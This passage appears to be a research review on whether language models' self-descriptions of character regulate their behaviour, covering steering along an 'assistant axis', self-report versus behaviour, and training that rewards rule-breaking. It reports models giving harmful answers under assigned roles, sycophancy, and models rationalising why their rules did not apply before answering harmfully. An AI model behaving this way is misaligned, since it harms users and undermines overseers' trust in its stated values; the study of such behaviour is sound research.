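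The two versions knew about the same amount, as their accuracy on factual questions differed by at most about 2 percentage points when they had to answer. But when Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know", the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions had answered correctly. It was also more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong. Putting the belief in the prompt instead reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

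This is good evidence for a standing influence, but the belief was a poor estimate of the model's ability, since it changed while the ability stayed almost the same. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the incapable version's belief would change after a run of correct answers. The belief may not have been specifically about the self, because the models' judgements about other people shifted by similar amounts. The training may have taught the model a pessimistic view of people's abilities in general, which it then applied to itself.

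### A direction that changes both words and actions

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a model's character in its activations. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or pirate, and also as their usual selves. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the usual assistant to get a direction v, the "assistant axis". The further a model's activations lie along this axis, the more the model resembles the usual assistant.

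Steering along this direction changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as an economist, it still named its developer if asked where it came from. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering also changed the models' behaviour. When prompts assigned them a harmful role, they gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, and steering towards the assistant made these answers much less common. Wu and colleagues found a similar direction for each belief, and adding it to an untrained model produced up to 30 to 60 per cent of the training's effect on the questionnaire, depending on the model.

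A common cause would explain these results as well as regulation would. The trait representation may produce both the self-description and the conduct, as the heat sensor did with the dashboard light and the fan. To test whether the words themselves affect conduct, researchers could change "I am careful" to "I am reckless" in a model's earlier reply while holding its activations along the trait direction constant. If the model's next command became more reckless, the words would be affecting it through something other than that direction.

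The trait representation tracks the character the model is playing, and changing it changes behaviour. If it were also the self-model that regulates conduct, the character should return to its target after a disturbance. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the usual assistant when they helped with code, and drifted away from it when the conversation was about a user's emotional problems or AI consciousness. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis. So if a model returns to its usual character when someone asks about code, the question is probably enough to explain the return.

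Lu and colleagues then added a correction of their own, which changes the activations h to

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v measures how far the activations point along the axis, v has length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 10, the formula adds 3v to the activations when h·v is 7 and leaves them unchanged when it is 12. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without making the models less capable. The formula measures a deviation and corrects it, as a control structure should, but researchers supplied both the target and the comparison. If the models already had a correction of this kind, it was too weak to prevent many of the harmful answers.

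### Do models behave as they say they do?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then tested behaviours such as risk-taking and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction predicted by studies of people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness they reported but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

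Broad traits only weakly predict particular actions in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for the specific task. The table gives the average correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour, within one conversation and across separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
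|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the sycophancy result, the model's stated intention may act as a reference signal, since the model's behaviour matches it only while it is in the conversation. Reading the questionnaire could also have shifted both the answers and the behaviour, because the questions describe a way of behaving, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with the opposite ones.

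The match between self-reported honesty and behaviour mostly survived the separation, which suggests that something lasting in the model shapes both. On stereotypes, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more biased responses, so the stated intention wasn't an effective target. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

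Even when a model predicts its own behaviour accurately, the prediction may contain little information specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour on nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's behaviour.

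These weak correlations are stronger evidence against treating the model's self-description as an estimate of its behaviour than against treating it as a reference signal, although a reference signal that rarely affects behaviour does little to regulate it.

### Self-descriptions that follow behaviour

A narrower kind of self-description comes closest to a state estimate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. They took the labels from the model's behaviour before training and penalised changes in its ordinary answers. Its behaviour still drifted slightly, so some labels became wrong. On test questions where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time.

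Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another. The changes that most affected the model's answer also tended to most affect its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better, the correlation was 0.53. This suggests that answering and explaining had come to share much of their processing. The explanations therefore kept up with the behaviour, as an estimate should, but they were not used to control it, since the model gave its answer and its explanation in response to separate prompts.

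Carefulness is harder to estimate than the effect of one hint. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network represents its answer to a particular prompt while processing that prompt, but doesn't represent a tendency across many situations in any single run. A model can still describe such a tendency correctly if training taught it the right words. Similarly, Lindsey notes that a model can correctly call itself a transformer without having inspected its own structure.

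### A standing influence or a correcting loop

The two kinds of influence make different predictions about what happens under pressure. Let n be how carefully a model would act in some situation without the description, and b how carefully it acts with it:

standing influence: b = n + g

correcting loop: b = n + k(r − b)

Here g is a fixed push, r is the target and k is the strength of the correction. Suppose n is normally 50, g is 20, r is 80 and k is 2. Both equations then give a carefulness of 70. If an impatient user lowers n to 20, the standing influence gives 40 and the loop gives 60, because the loop's correction grows with the gap between carefulness and the target. If a nervous user raises n to 95, the standing influence raises carefulness to 115, while the loop lowers it to 85.

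None of the training studies measured this, but one tested whether a learned character survives training that rewards the opposite behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with rules to avoid harm and never cheat on a test, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. After 60 steps with these rewards, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of disguised harmful requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same steps. By 120 steps the two were about level, so the character training had only delayed the change. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution made little difference to this delay. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their earlier behaviour.

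The models did often compare the request with their rules. In 92 per cent of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the written reasoning argued that the rules didn't cover the case, compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. A reference signal should lead the model to change the act, but here the model reinterpreted the rule and went ahead. The reasoning may also have justified an answer that the network was going to give anyway. The experiment is a harsher test than asking whether a description can correct an occasional lapse, because the rewards changed the model's weights.

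Li and colleagues saw the same kind of reinterpretation in their email tests, and reduced it from 20 to 2 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B by explaining the values behind each rule. Khursheed and colleagues found that reasons made little difference. Their models learned to justify the same choices differently, some citing the constitution and others American interests, but all learned to break the rules when rewarded for it.

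The evidence supports the idea that a model's description of its own character has a standing influence on its behaviour, which can be large and extend to unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't yet show that a model uses this description to detect and correct its own deviations. Llama-3.3-70B may not have needed such a description to restart under steering.

Researchers could test for a loop by steering the coding agent towards recklessness while it writes ten commands. The prompt would include "I am a careful assistant" on some runs and no self-description on others. On half of each kind of run, the researchers would replace the reckless commands in the agent's record with careful ones. If the description is a reference signal, the agent should grow more careful over the ten commands when the reckless ones stay in its record, and this effect should be stronger when the prompt includes the description.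 An agent that merely imitates its own record would instead grow less careful when the reckless commands stay there.
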